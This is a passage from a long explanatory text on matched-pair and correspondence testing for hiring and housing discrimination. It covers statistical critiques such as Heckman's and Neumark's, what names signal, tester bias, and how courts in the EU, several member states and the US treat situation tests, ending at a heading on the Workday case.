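Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, graded 97 of the firms by how much more often they contacted white applicants than black ones. A full ranking from 1 to 97 would have contained many errors, so the researchers put firms in the same grade unless they had good reason to separate them. They counted putting two firms in the wrong order as four times as bad as putting them in the right order was good, so ranking one firm below another was worthwhile only if the probability of being right was above 80%.

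This rule produced three grades, with two firms in the worst. The researchers then added information about industries, because industry explained more than half of the variation between firms. That gave four grades, with nine firms in the worst and eleven in the best. Firms in the worst grade contacted white applicants 23% more often than black applicants. The researchers expected about 5.6% of all pairs of firms to be ranked in the wrong order.

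Taking industry into account improves the grades on average, but it makes a car dealer's grade depend partly on how other car dealers behave. This is reasonable for an official deciding where to look first, but much less fair as a public judgement on one company. The grades also depend on the details of the analysis. The 2023 draft used the same experiment and also took account of industry, but put only five firms in the worst grade.

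The *New York Times* reported the two most extreme results in an article that WRAL TechWire republished as *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs*. AutoNation, a car retailer, contacted white applicants 43% more often than black applicants. At Genuine Parts, which sells car parts, the gap was 33%. Genuine Parts replied that it was always evaluating its practices, and AutoNation did not respond.

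Kline and colleagues argued that publicity might change firms' behaviour faster than slow, expensive enforcement. If nobody knows which firms do badly, applicants cannot avoid biased employers and executives cannot compare their firm with others. In the 2023 draft, they acknowledged that people often misread uncertain estimates, which was partly why they offered simple grades. They added that the results were not a legal assessment that any firm had broken the law. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on job discrimination, had seen the data but told the *Times* that it could not base an investigation on an academic study. Some critics rejected the label of discrimination altogether. The Federalist, a conservative magazine, argued that the black names in the experiment also suggested poverty.

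The applications were three to four and a half years old when the firms' names were published, and some firms may have changed how they hire since then. The case for naming firms is strongest for those with large, precisely measured gaps and for the best performers, whose methods others might copy. Firms that made more of their calls from a few central telephone numbers, a sign of centralised recruitment, had smaller gaps.

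### Differences between groups, countries and periods

The 9% gap at these large firms is small by American standards. Kline and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis by the sociologist Lincoln Quillian and others, which combined many experiments and found that white applicants typically received 36% more callbacks than black ones. The new gap is smaller partly because employers contacted nearly three times the share of applicants contacted in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, which makes a gap of 2.1 percentage points a much smaller percentage of the total. Two other recent American experiments found similar gaps, of 2.4 and 2.6 points. Quillian told the *Times* that large firms also tend to discriminate less. The same article cites research in which Latino and Asian American applicants faced less discrimination than black applicants, though they too received fewer calls than white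 ones.

*The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens and colleagues, 2021) combined correspondence tests published between 2005 and 2020 to compare ten grounds of discrimination. It found that disabled, older and less physically attractive applicants faced discrimination about as severe as that against ethnic minorities.

There is little sign of a general decline in hiring discrimination. Across 90 hiring experiments in six Western countries, racial and ethnic discrimination fell over recent decades only in France, where it went from very high to high, and it rose in the Netherlands. The gap for ethnic minorities tends to widen when jobs are scarce in Western Europe, but this pattern is not consistent in North American experiments. PsyPost reports a meta-analysis in which bias against female job applicants declined over time while bias against male applicants stayed about the same.

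Such comparisons are difficult because experiments in different countries and decades also test different jobs and use different applicants. *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (2026), which covers job and housing tests from 2000 to 2024, uses a statistical model that accounts separately for the study, the group, the place and the year.

### How many pairs does a claim need?

The number of pairs needed depends mostly on how large a gap the investigator wants to detect. The table shows roughly how many pairs would give McNemar's test an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, if an employer invites 25% of majority applicants and all its answers are independent.

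| Share of minority applicants invited | Gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 points | 50 |
| 10% | 15 points | 100 |
| 20% | 5 points | 1,100 |
| 23% | 2 points | 7,200 |

One pair can document a particular event. If an agent tells a black caller that a flat is taken and offers it to a white caller half an hour later, chance is a less plausible explanation than it would be for an unanswered CV. But the pair does not show how the agent usually behaves.

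A few dozen pairs can be enough to show that a firm discriminates severely against minority applicants, provided that the pairs cover different vacancies and the investigator did not pick the firm out of hundreds because of its results. They are too few to show that a firm does not discriminate, since they would probably miss a gap of 5 points. Kline and colleagues sent most firms about 500 pairs, which is why most of the firms they flagged had measured gaps of at least 4 points.

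Measuring an average gap of 2 points takes thousands of pairs, but these can be spread across a market, with only one or two for each employer. Such an average can hide discrimination. In the experiment on large firms, employers contacted men and women equally often overall, yet the gap between men and women had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across firms, more than the gap for race. According to the *Times* article, Builders FirstSource, a building supplier, contacted men more than twice as often as women, while Ascena, which owned women's clothing brands, contacted women 66% more often than men.

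## What else could explain a gap between matched applicants?

Even if the sample is large enough to rule out luck, a gap doesn't show what the employers were reacting to. They may have made different assumptions about the two applicants where the CVs gave no information. The name on a CV may have suggested poverty or foreign birth as well as race. When testers apply in person, one of them may be better at interviews.

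### What the application leaves out

Researchers can give two applicants the same degree and experience, but an employer still has to guess how quick or reliable each would be. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that if these traits vary more in one group than in the other, a gap can appear between matched applicants even when employers think both groups are equally good on average and have no preference between them. Heckman repeated the argument in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998).

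Suppose an employer scores each applicant by adding visible quality, which the CV shows, to unseen quality, and calls back anyone whose total is above 1. Two CVs, one from each group, both have a visible quality of 0. Unseen quality is normally distributed with an average of 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in group A and 0.8 in group B. An applicant with either CV needs an unseen quality above 1, which is 1 standard deviation above average for group A and 1.25 for group B. The callback rates are 15.9% and 10.6%. Although the employer applies the same cutoff to everyone, group A gets 50% more callbacks, about the same advantage as Bertrand and Mullainathan found for white names.

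If both CVs have a visible quality of 2, applicants miss out only when their unseen quality is below −1. This is rarer in group B, where unseen quality varies less, so the rates become 84.1% and 89.4% and the gap reverses. The last column of the table adds real discrimination by assuming that the employer also takes 0.2 off every group B applicant's score.

| Visible quality | Group A | Group B | Group B with a penalty of 0.2 |
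|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 89.4% | 84.1% |

Even with the penalty, the two strong CVs do equally well, so a test that used only strong CVs would miss the discrimination. Heckman concluded that audits can find discrimination where none exists and hide it where it does.

He also suggested that weak applications and a wider spread among white workers might together explain the American results. The economist David Neumark replied that nobody knows which group has the wider spread, or how invented applicants compare with real ones. In this model, though, a callback rate below 50% means that the typical applicant falls short of the cutoff, as in the top row. Most hiring tests have rates that low, so the error in them would favour whichever group varies more.

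Riach and Rich complained that Heckman and Siegelman never named a hidden trait that could produce the gaps. They asked what such a trait could be if women faced discrimination at expensive restaurants but not at cheaper ones. Unequal spread could produce that pattern. An expensive restaurant presumably has a higher cutoff, so the same CV could leave an applicant well below the cutoff there but close to it at a cheaper restaurant. In the table, the gap between groups A and B vanishes at the cutoff. Riach and Rich had a stronger argument when they called the case "not proven", since Heckman and Siegelman had shown only that unequal spread could mislead researchers, not that it had.

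The objection is much weaker when the outcome is an amount instead of a yes or no. A car dealer who quotes a price does not apply a cutoff, so if the dealer assumes two groups are the same on average, a difference in spread alone should not change the average price. The racial gaps in Chicago car prices are therefore harder to explain this way than a gap in callbacks.

### Neumark's correction

Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012) shows how to separate discrimination from a difference between groups in the spread of unobserved qualifications. The method requires CVs of varied quality, because better qualifications change the callback rate by different amounts in groups with different spreads.

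In the table, raising visible quality from 0 to 2 takes group A from 15.9% to 84.1%. On a bell curve, that is a move of 2 standard deviations, from 1 below the cutoff to 1 above it. The penalised group B goes from 6.7% to 84.1%, a move of 2.5, from 1.5 below to 1 above. If employers value the extra quality equally in both groups, the standard deviation in group B must be 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 times that in group A. At a visible quality of 0, group B is then 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 points short of the cutoff and group A is 1 point short, so the penalty is 0.2 points. With real data, researchers estimate the penalty and the spread together using a heteroskedastic probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes.

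The correction assumes that employers apply a cutoff and that unseen quality follows a bell curve. It also needs at least one qualification that employers value equally in both groups, which is the easiest assumption to doubt. Employers might value a year of schooling less if they think black applicants went to worse schools, or they might discriminate only against well-educated black applicants. Neumark offers a partial check. If the groups differ only in the spread of unseen quality, every qualification should have a weaker effect in one group by the same proportion. The assumption could still be false if the data pass this check, but that becomes less likely as the number of qualifications grows.

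The model is also a little artificial for written applications. Employers see only the CV of a fictitious applicant, so identical CVs should lead them all to the same decision. To explain why they decide differently, Neumark supposes that firms differ in how much hidden qualities matter to them, or that employers make random errors when they guess at those qualities.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used both stronger and weaker CVs, so Neumark could apply the correction to their data. Stronger CVs raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for black names. On Neumark's assumptions, the smaller increase for black names suggests a wider spread among black applicants. He estimated that it was 15% to 37% wider, although none of these differences was statistically significant. When callbacks are rare, a wider spread helps a group, so the original gap of about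 3 percentage points would understate the discrimination. Employers' lower valuation of black applicants accounted for 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on the specification, and the wider spread offset part of that.

These estimates have standard errors of about 4 points, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 for the uncorrected gap. They make it unlikely that a difference in spread created the gap, but they are too imprecise to show that discrimination was two or three times worse than it had seemed.

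Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to the ten studies they could find with suitable data, all of which had originally reported discrimination. The finding held in the four housing studies, from Sweden, Spain and the United States. In the six hiring studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. One example was an apparent 3-point penalty for British immigrants in Canada, which Neumark and Rich considered spurious.

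The results for hiring weaken the impression that every test finds discrimination, but they do not show that half the findings were false. An estimate can lose significance just because the correction makes it less precise, without falling to zero. Researchers could settle more of these cases by varying the quality of their CVs, which takes little extra work in a correspondence test. Most have sent CVs of a single standard, so nobody can apply the correction to their results.

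### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Even if assumptions about hidden qualities explain a gap, the employer may still have discriminated. Economists distinguish between two motives for discrimination. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker modelled, an employer who dislikes a group treats its members as if they were less productive than they are. In statistical discrimination, an employer who lacks information about an applicant relies on beliefs, accurate or not, about the applicant's group.

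An employer who rejects Mohammed in the belief that immigrants usually speak poor Swedish has treated him worse than Erik because of his group, however good or bad his own Swedish is. IZA World of Labor notes that this can be a rational way to hire with limited information but is illegal. Under US regulations, employers must judge people by their own capacities and not by "any characteristics generally attributed to the group". Neumark and Rich found European law less explicit, but it seems to treat the practice as direct discrimination. A correspondence test measures this kind of discrimination together with the kind that comes from dislike of a group, and the combined effect is the right measure of unequal treatment.

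This reply clearly covers assumptions about averages, but assumptions about spread are more contentious. Neumark knows of no legal writing that treats them as discriminatory, and he regards the gap they cause as largely an artefact of the test. Real applicants range from weak to strong, so a group that loses callbacks at one end gains them at the other. Researchers standardise their applicants at one level, so they see only the loss or only the gain.

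That is a good reason not to use an uncorrected gap to estimate how a whole group fares in the market. The argument is less convincing for individuals. A weak applicant from group B who loses an interview because of the group's reputation does not benefit when a strong applicant from group B gains one. The American regulation also seems to be worded broadly enough to include beliefs about how much a group varies.

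The motive still matters for reducing discrimination, because better information might sway an employer who uses group membership to guess about applicants, but not one who dislikes the group. Researchers usually test for the motive by adding details to the applications. If the gap shrinks, employers were probably using group membership to guess at those details.

The results have been mixed. In a Canadian experiment by Philip Oreopoulos, employers said in a survey that foreign names made them worry about language skills. Oreopoulos had added information that should have reassured them, but in many cases the results still did not fit that explanation. Michael Ewens and colleagues found that evidence from American landlords fitted statistical discrimination better. In either experiment, an employer or landlord could have had both motives.

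### What a name conveys

Names can follow social class as well as race. In New York State birth records from 1994 to 2012, about 92% of boys named DaQuan and about 92% of boys named Jabari had black mothers. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, used these birth records to select names and asked 7,881 Americans what race they associated with them. Respondents identified a black name as black 91.8% of the time if it was in the quarter of names given by the least educated mothers, and 59.5% of the time if it was in the quarter given by the most educated. They identified black first names as black 82.5% of the time with a typically black surname and 66.5% with a typically white one.

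The names that employers most reliably recognise as black are also ones that less educated mothers tend to choose, so they can signal class as well as race. Names popular with educated black mothers avoid this problem, but many employers will not realise that the applicant is black. If 40% of employers mistake a black applicant for a white one, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 6.

Gaddis thinks the choice of names may explain some conflicting results. Three teams tested how American employers treated black and white applicants with degrees from for-profit colleges, at about the same time and in many of the same cities. The team that found no racial discrimination had given its black applicants ordinary or typically white first names and relied on surnames to signal race. The studies also differed in other ways, so the names are only one possible reason.

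It is also unclear how far results for distinctive names apply to other black applicants. Only 18.9% of black children born in New York State in those years had a first name that black mothers chose more often than white mothers did.

*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) examined what people infer from names besides race, using five surveys with 11,530 respondents and 1,000 combinations of first name and surname. Respondents guessed that people with black names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names, and they ranked Hispanic names lower still. One survey stated each person's education. Respondents still placed black names in a lower class when both people had finished only high school or both had a public university degree. The difference shrank, but did not disappear,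 when both had an Ivy League degree.

These surveys asked people directly about class, which a recruiter skimming CVs may never consider. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers in their experiment inferred class from the names. *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* (Butler and Homola, 2017) tested this with an audit that used many names, comparing the replies with public records on the economic status of people with each name. According to Crabtree and colleagues, these signals of status did not influence the replies.

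Abel and Burger (2023), in *Unpacking Name-Based Race Discrimination*, dealt with the problem more directly by comparing people who read a given name as black with people who read the same name as white. This holds constant everything else about the name, including how common it is among poor families. According to IZA, which published the paper, 1,500 Americans judged 30 first names and were paid for accurate answers. Those who read a name as black expected the person to be less educated and less productive than did those who read the same name as white. In a separate hiring experiment with data on real workers, Abel and Burger found that participants were 30 percentage points more likely to hire workers they perceived as white.

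This is good evidence against the suggestion, made by some critics of the tests on large American firms, that the class associations of particular names explain the whole penalty. It also shows that assumptions about class and education can follow from race itself. If an employer assumes that an applicant is poor because she is black, that assumption is part of the discrimination she suffers, and a researcher who removed it from the estimate would remove part of what the test should measure. Some critics go further and deny that anyone can vary race by itself.

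If an employer would react just as badly to a white name that sounds working-class, the test would exaggerate the penalty for race, at least for black applicants with ordinary names. To find out how much of a gap is due to class, Crabtree and colleagues recommend including white and black names from several social classes.

Names can also make an applicant seem foreign. Jacquemet and Yannelis (2012), in *Indiscriminate Discrimination*, sent CVs to Chicago employers under Anglo-Saxon names, African-American names and invented foreign names whose origin most Americans could not identify. Anglo-Saxon names received nearly a third more callbacks than either of the other two groups. Jacquemet and Yannelis inferred that employers favour their own group over all outsiders. Part of the penalty for African-American names may therefore be a penalty for unfamiliarity, but two different prejudices may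 also have produced similar gaps by coincidence.

First names go in and out of fashion, so a name can also suggest its owner's age. Neither Gaddis nor Crabtree and colleagues asked respondents to guess ages. The simplest precaution is to state an age or graduation date on both applications.

### Testers who differ or know the purpose

Heckman and Siegelman called the lack of clear criteria for matching testers the "Achilles heel" of in-person audits. They also pointed out that close matching can make the remaining differences matter more. When two testers have the same education and experience, an employer has to choose on something else, and a slightly warmer manner may decide who gets the job.

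The results for individual pairs of testers in Heckman show how large such differences can be. One pair in a Denver study made 53 visits. Employers offered a job to the black tester alone ten times and never to the white tester alone. If the testers were equally good and the employers had no preference, a split that lopsided would occur about 1 time in 500. In another Denver pair, the white tester alone got an offer five times and the black tester alone never did. Differences between the employers could explain these results, but differences between the testers are more likely to.

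Heckman wrote that "only a zealot" would see pervasive discrimination in the combined results from Denver, Chicago and Washington. The Denver results do support him, since employers there offered a job only to the black tester in 12 tests and only to the white tester in 7. But the Washington results do not, because only the white tester received an offer in 46 tests and only the black tester in 14. All five pairs of testers in Washington showed a gap in the same direction, so one unusually charming white tester could not have caused the pattern.

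The testers' training is one possible explanation, since it affected every pair. Before the Urban Institute's tests, trainers told the testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States". A black tester who expects rejection may unintentionally seem less confident and be rejected as a result. In 1969, the British sociologist Robin Ward raised the possibility that testers want to prove discrimination.

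Political and Economic Planning had hired actors partly to avoid these problems, and a Canadian team later did the same. Riach and Rich defend that choice by arguing that actors know how to keep up a role through a long interview. Professional skill should reduce accidental differences in manner, but an actor can still know what the study is about. However, correspondence tests, which have no testers, also find gaps, so testers' behaviour cannot be the main reason the method as a whole finds discrimination.

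### Jobs and people outside the tests

In-person hiring tests have mostly covered entry-level, low-skilled jobs, because it is hard to train testers to pass as experienced specialists. Correspondence tests have covered a wider range of jobs, including accountants and computer analysts. But researchers should be careful when comparing occupations. IZA World of Labor points out that CVs for some jobs contain more information than others, which leaves employers less to guess. In the Swedish experiment, the gap might therefore have been narrower for skilled jobs because those CVs contained more information, rather than because the employers were fairer.

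Testers who respond to advertisements also miss vacancies that employers fill through acquaintances or by promoting their own staff. If those channels favour people who resemble the existing workforce, a minority applicant could be at a disadvantage even if employers treated all applicants for advertised jobs equally.

Callbacks also don't measure pay or promotion. In Becker's model, a prejudiced employer might willingly hire a black worker at a lower wage. Neumark and Rich note that minimum wages and equal pay laws can make this difficult, and the employer may then refuse to hire black workers at all. A correspondence test would detect the refusal but not the low wage, so employers in a country with a smaller callback gap do not necessarily discriminate less.

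The tests also don't account for where people choose to apply. Researchers send invented applicants to every suitable vacancy, including those at firms that real minority applicants may avoid. Heckman argues that the discrimination that matters in a market occurs at the firms where minority workers actually end up. Suppose 30 of 100 employers refuse to hire black workers. If black workers know which 30 and the other 70 have enough equally good jobs, they may lose little, even though a test of all 100 would find a large gap.

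Those conditions are hard to meet. Applicants rarely know which firms to avoid, and avoiding prejudiced firms can mean lower pay or a longer commute. Heckman's argument is a good reason not to convert a callback gap directly into an estimate of lost jobs or wages, but an employer who turns away black applicants is discriminating even if few of them apply.

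## What do courts and regulators accept as proof?

A court has to rule for one side even when a rival explanation remains open. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must prove the facts, which rejected applicants can seldom do. European law eases this burden, while American law leaves most of it with the claimant.

### The shifting burden of proof in the EU

Under EU equality law, the claimant must first establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination took place, and the defendant must then prove that it did not. The Court of Justice of the European Union developed this rule in equal-pay cases from 1989 onwards, and the race and employment directives of 2000 extended it to other grounds. The rule does not apply in criminal trials.

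The first step can be fairly easy. Ringelheim (2019) explains in *The Burden of Proof in Anti-discrimination Proceedings* that the Irish Labour Court held that discrimination need not be the most likely explanation, as long as the court could reasonably infer it from the proven facts. This standard is much lower than statistical significance. In the earlier example of 100 employers, an employer that invited only the majority applicant had at most a one in three chance of being a discriminator, but under the Irish standard it might still have to explain its decision.

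Claimants often fail because they cannot link the bad treatment to the protected attribute. Belgium's Constitutional Court requires facts that seem to indicate an unlawful motive, and most EU member states require something similar. A situation test supplies this link by comparing how two people who are similar except for the protected attribute are treated. Belgian legislation gives two examples of facts that can raise a presumption of discrimination: repeated bad treatment of people who share a trait, and better treatment of a comparable person without it. Ringelheim argues that a conclusive situation test combines the two.

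A matched pair gives an investigator a comparator without access to the employer's files. Without a test, a claimant may never find one. Galina Meister, a Russian systems engineer, applied to a German company whose requirements she met. It rejected her without an interview, advertised the same job again and rejected her a second time. She asked for the file of the person it had hired. The Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that EU law gave her no right to see it, although the company's refusal to disclose anything could count, alongside other facts, towards a presumption of discrimination.

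Once a test has raised the presumption of discrimination, the defendant will usually dispute that the testers were well matched. An employer might prove that the vacancy closed between the two approaches, or that one tester interviewed better. Careful records of the order of the approaches, the testers' profiles and each conversation are most useful to the claimant at this stage. An employer who admits treating the applicants differently because of race has very few lawful justifications.

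Ringelheim distinguishes two ways of using a test in court. A real applicant can cite a test of the same employer to support other evidence, or a tester rejected by the employer can sue, with the test as the main evidence. The Hungarian bureau in the leaflet case used the second. A test with invented applicants can be used only in the first way, because the rejected applicant doesn't exist and can't sue.

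An equality body may be able to avoid this problem where national law lets it sue in its own name. In *Feryn* (2008), the Belgian equality body sued an employer who had said publicly that he would not recruit people of Moroccan origin. The Court of Justice accepted that such a statement could raise a presumption of discrimination even though no victim had come forward. A court might not treat a series of rejected CVs the same way, because they are less explicit than a public statement.

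### France, Belgium, Sweden and Hungary

French courts first dealt with situation testing in criminal cases. The anti-racism group SOS Racisme sent groups of different ethnic origins to nightclubs and found that doormen turned away those of North African origin. An appeal court threw out the evidence as unfair, but in 2002 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, ruled that criminal judges could not exclude evidence merely because a party had obtained it unfairly. In 2006 parliament added an article to the Penal Code under which a refusal can be an offence even if the victim applied only to prove discrimination. The wording appears to require a real person, so a CV from an invented applicant would not be enough by itself.

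Prosecutors in France cannot rely on the burden of proof shifting to the defendant, so a test must help prove the offence. Ringelheim found that French courts are strict about this and generally want other evidence to support the test result.

Belgium has changed its rules several times. A 2003 law listed situation tests among the facts that could create a presumption of discrimination, but its 2007 replacement did not mention them. In 2017 the Brussels region recognised them again for employment cases. It allowed tests by officials, by victims, and by equality bodies or associations supporting a victim, but only where there was already reason to suspect discrimination. Officials and associations also needed a complaint or report. A 2018 federal law let labour inspectors run tests under similarly tight conditions, which parliament relaxed in 2022.

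Requiring prior suspicion makes a positive test result more convincing and protects employers from random checks. But many employers who discriminate attract no complaints, and they won't be tested if a complaint is required first.

In Sweden, law students tested nightclubs, and one club, Escape, admitted ethnic Swedes but turned away students with immigrant backgrounds. The Supreme Court accepted the test as evidence in 2008 and awarded the students damages. It awarded less because they had deliberately exposed themselves to a refusal, but it did not reject the claim on that ground.

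Hungary's 2003 equality law looks more generous to claimants than the EU rule. On its wording, the burden of proof shifts if the claimant has a protected attribute and has suffered a disadvantage. In practice, according to Ringelheim, the Hungarian Supreme Court has also required a causal link, which a test can help show. A 2004 decree let Hungary's Equal Treatment Authority send testers during its own investigations. The national ombudsman took over the authority's work in 2021.

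Some countries have no settled position on situation testing. In Ireland, the legislation did not mention it, and as of 2019 nobody had used it in a discrimination case.

In 2024 the EU adopted two directives setting minimum standards for equality bodies, with a deadline of 19 June 2026 for putting them into national law. These bodies already played very different roles. *Handbook on Identifying and Using Equality Data in Legal Casework* (Ilieva, 2024) lists investigating, mediating, litigating and deciding cases among them. Under the directives, every equality body must be able to inquire into suspected discrimination and submit observations to a court. It must also have at least one stronger power: to sue for victims, to join their cases or to sue in its own name. Governments must give the bodies the resources they need. The directives therefore make it easier for a public body to act on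 a test result, but they leave most questions about admissible evidence to national law.

### Who can sue in the United States?

An American federal court will hear a case only if the claimant has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A tester who never wanted the flat they asked about might seem to have suffered no such injury.

In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a tester who is lied to about available housing because of her race can sue under the Fair Housing Act, even if she expected the lie and did not intend to rent. Sylvia Coleman, a black tester, asked several times in 1978 about flats owned by Havens near Richmond, Virginia. Staff told her that nothing was available but told a white tester, Kent Willis, that there were vacancies. The Act forbids anyone to tell a person, because of race, that a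 home is unavailable when it is available, so the court treated the false answer itself as an injury. Willis could not sue on this ground because he had been told the truth.

The court also let the organisation that employed the testers sue on its own behalf. The organisation counselled people looking for homes, and it said that Havens's false information had disrupted that work and forced it to divert resources.

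Job testers are in a weaker position because Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, gives them no equivalent right to truthful information about vacancies. In 1994 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against testers who had applied to an employment agency. The law at the time of the tests did not provide for damages, and the testers could not show that the agency was likely to discriminate against them again. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the appeals court in Chicago let two black testers sue under Title VII, reasoning that the unequal treatment was an injury even though they did not want the job. It rejected their claim under an older law that protects the right to make contracts, because they never intended to make one. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement.

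The Supreme Court has, however, become stricter about standing in general. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other suspects. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could seek damages for the error. The court held that a violation of a statute is not by itself a concrete injury.

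*Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023) was a more direct challenge to testers. Deborah Laufer, who is disabled, had sued hundreds of hotels whose websites lacked information about accessible rooms, although she had no plans to stay in them. She then dropped her cases, and the Supreme Court dismissed this one without deciding whether she had standing. Coleman's claim was stronger than Laufer's, since Havens had lied to Coleman because of her race, while the hotels gave everyone the same incomplete information.

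In 2024 the court narrowed the other half of *Havens*, ruling that a group of doctors opposed to abortion could not challenge the approval of an abortion drug just because it had spent money opposing the drug. The opinion called *Havens* an unusual case and tied it to the harm done to an existing counselling service. A fair housing group that also advises renters can still claim that kind of harm, but a group whose only loss is the cost of its own tests probably cannot. None of these rulings overturned *Havens*, so a real tester who receives a false answer because of race still has the safest claim.

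Standing allows a claimant to sue but does not prove discrimination. In the United States, when the evidence is indirect, the employer usually has to offer a legitimate reason for its decision, but the claimant must still persuade the court that discrimination was the true cause. The employer can therefore win if the evidence is evenly balanced, whereas an EU defendant loses if it fails to disprove a presumption of discrimination. This makes a matched pair most useful in the United States for attacking the employer's stated reason. For example, an employer who says it wanted more experience will struggle to explain why it interviewed a white applicant with no more experience than the applicant it rejected.

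### Deception, entrapment and privacy

Testers lie to people who have not agreed to take part, and take up some of their time. An invented CV could also briefly push a real applicant off a shortlist. Defenders of the method, including Riach and Rich, reply that the burden on each employer is small and that no other method detects hidden discrimination as well. This defence is convincing when testers send only a few applications and withdraw them promptly. It is less convincing for repeated tests of small employers, who have less time to spare. A test of a firm's software might waste no recruiter's time.

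The complaint of entrapment is weaker. In American criminal law, entrapment is a defence for people whom the government induced to commit a crime they were not otherwise inclined to commit. A tester who asks whether a flat is available gives the landlord no more opportunity to discriminate than any other caller would. Pressing an agent to recommend an all-white neighbourhood would be different. The Brussels rules accordingly forbid provocation, but their definition goes well beyond the usual meaning of entrapment and includes even confirming a discriminatory practice when there was no strong sign of one beforehand.

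Secret recordings raise the hardest privacy questions. Courts in Belgium and Ireland have accepted them in some discrimination cases. In France, the criminal judges of the Court of Cassation accepted a secretly recorded telephone call in 2005, but its employment judges rejected one as unfair in 2013. In December 2023 the full court ended the automatic exclusion of such recordings in civil cases. French judges must now decide whether the recording is essential to the claimant's proof and whether the intrusion on privacy is proportionate. Some American states require everyone in a private conversation to consent to being recorded. Testers can avoid the need to record by writing down what happened straight away or by applying in writing.

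### The federal retreat from disparate impact

An ordinary matched pair detects disparate treatment, so it does not depend on US disparate-impact law, which the federal government has been abandoning since 2025. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025).

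In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June. These changes matter because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind these rules. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026, as Law360 reported in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

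Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims over jobs and housing. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the opinion does not change Title VII or bind the courts. By October, the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the agency's decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

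HUD (2026) proposed in January to remove its disparate-impact rule. Nixon Peabody notes in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) that removing the rule would not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

Group statistics also remain useful as evidence of intent. In *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), Religion Clause quotes the Office of Legal Counsel contrasting the guidelines with an approach that uses unequal effects to "smoke out intentional discrimination". The National Law Review advises employers that statistics that once supported a disparate-impact claim may now be used to prove intentional discrimination, which the EEOC is prioritising.

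Matched pairs may become more valuable now that agencies have stopped enforcing the law on neutral rules, since they provide direct evidence of unequal treatment. But they cannot replace that law, because they don't detect discrimination caused by a neutral rule such as the minimum height for warehouse staff.

### Testing leasing software

In September 2023, Open Communities, a fair housing organisation near Chicago, sued the landlord Harbor Group and the software company PERQ in an early case about a leasing chatbot. It alleged that the chatbot Harbor Group used identified people who wanted to pay with housing vouchers and told them the company did not accept vouchers. In *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023), the group describes an investigation that began with a renter's complaint and lasted more than six months.

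The group's published account mentions no matched pairs, and the investigators had little need for them because the alleged ban was explicit. The claim of race discrimination rested on disparate impact. According to the group, Black people made up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois, so a ban on vouchers would affect them disproportionately. Under such a ban, a Black tester and a white tester who both had vouchers would both have been refused.

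The parties settled in January 2024 without an admission of wrongdoing. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* reports that PERQ agreed not to provide automated leasing assistance that unlawfully rejected voucher holders. The defendants also accepted two years of monitoring.

Testers played a clearer part in a complaint against Tenant Turner, a platform for arranging viewings. The National Fair Housing Alliance and two Pennsylvania groups tested the platform, reviewed its listings and found that landlords could use it to stop voucher holders from booking their own viewings. The groups complained to the federal government in May 2024. Tenant Turner removed the feature and paid them $85,000, as the National Fair Housing Alliance announced in *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026). Tenant Turner denied that landlords had used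 the platform to discriminate.

Many state and local laws forbid landlords to discriminate by source of income, although the Fair Housing Act does not list it as a protected characteristic. Where such a law applies, a tester can detect direct discrimination on that ground by sending the same enquiry with and without mention of a housing voucher.

The law firm Spencer Fane, in *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk*, warns landlords that chatbots are easy to test. Testers can start conversations repeatedly and keep the transcripts instead of relying on memory. They may have to break a website's terms of service, because many sites ban false accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court ruled that researchers who wanted to test hiring sites with invented jobseekers would not commit a crime under the federal computer-fraud law by breaking the sites' terms. A site can still close the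 accounts, and might sue for breach of contract.

### The Workday case

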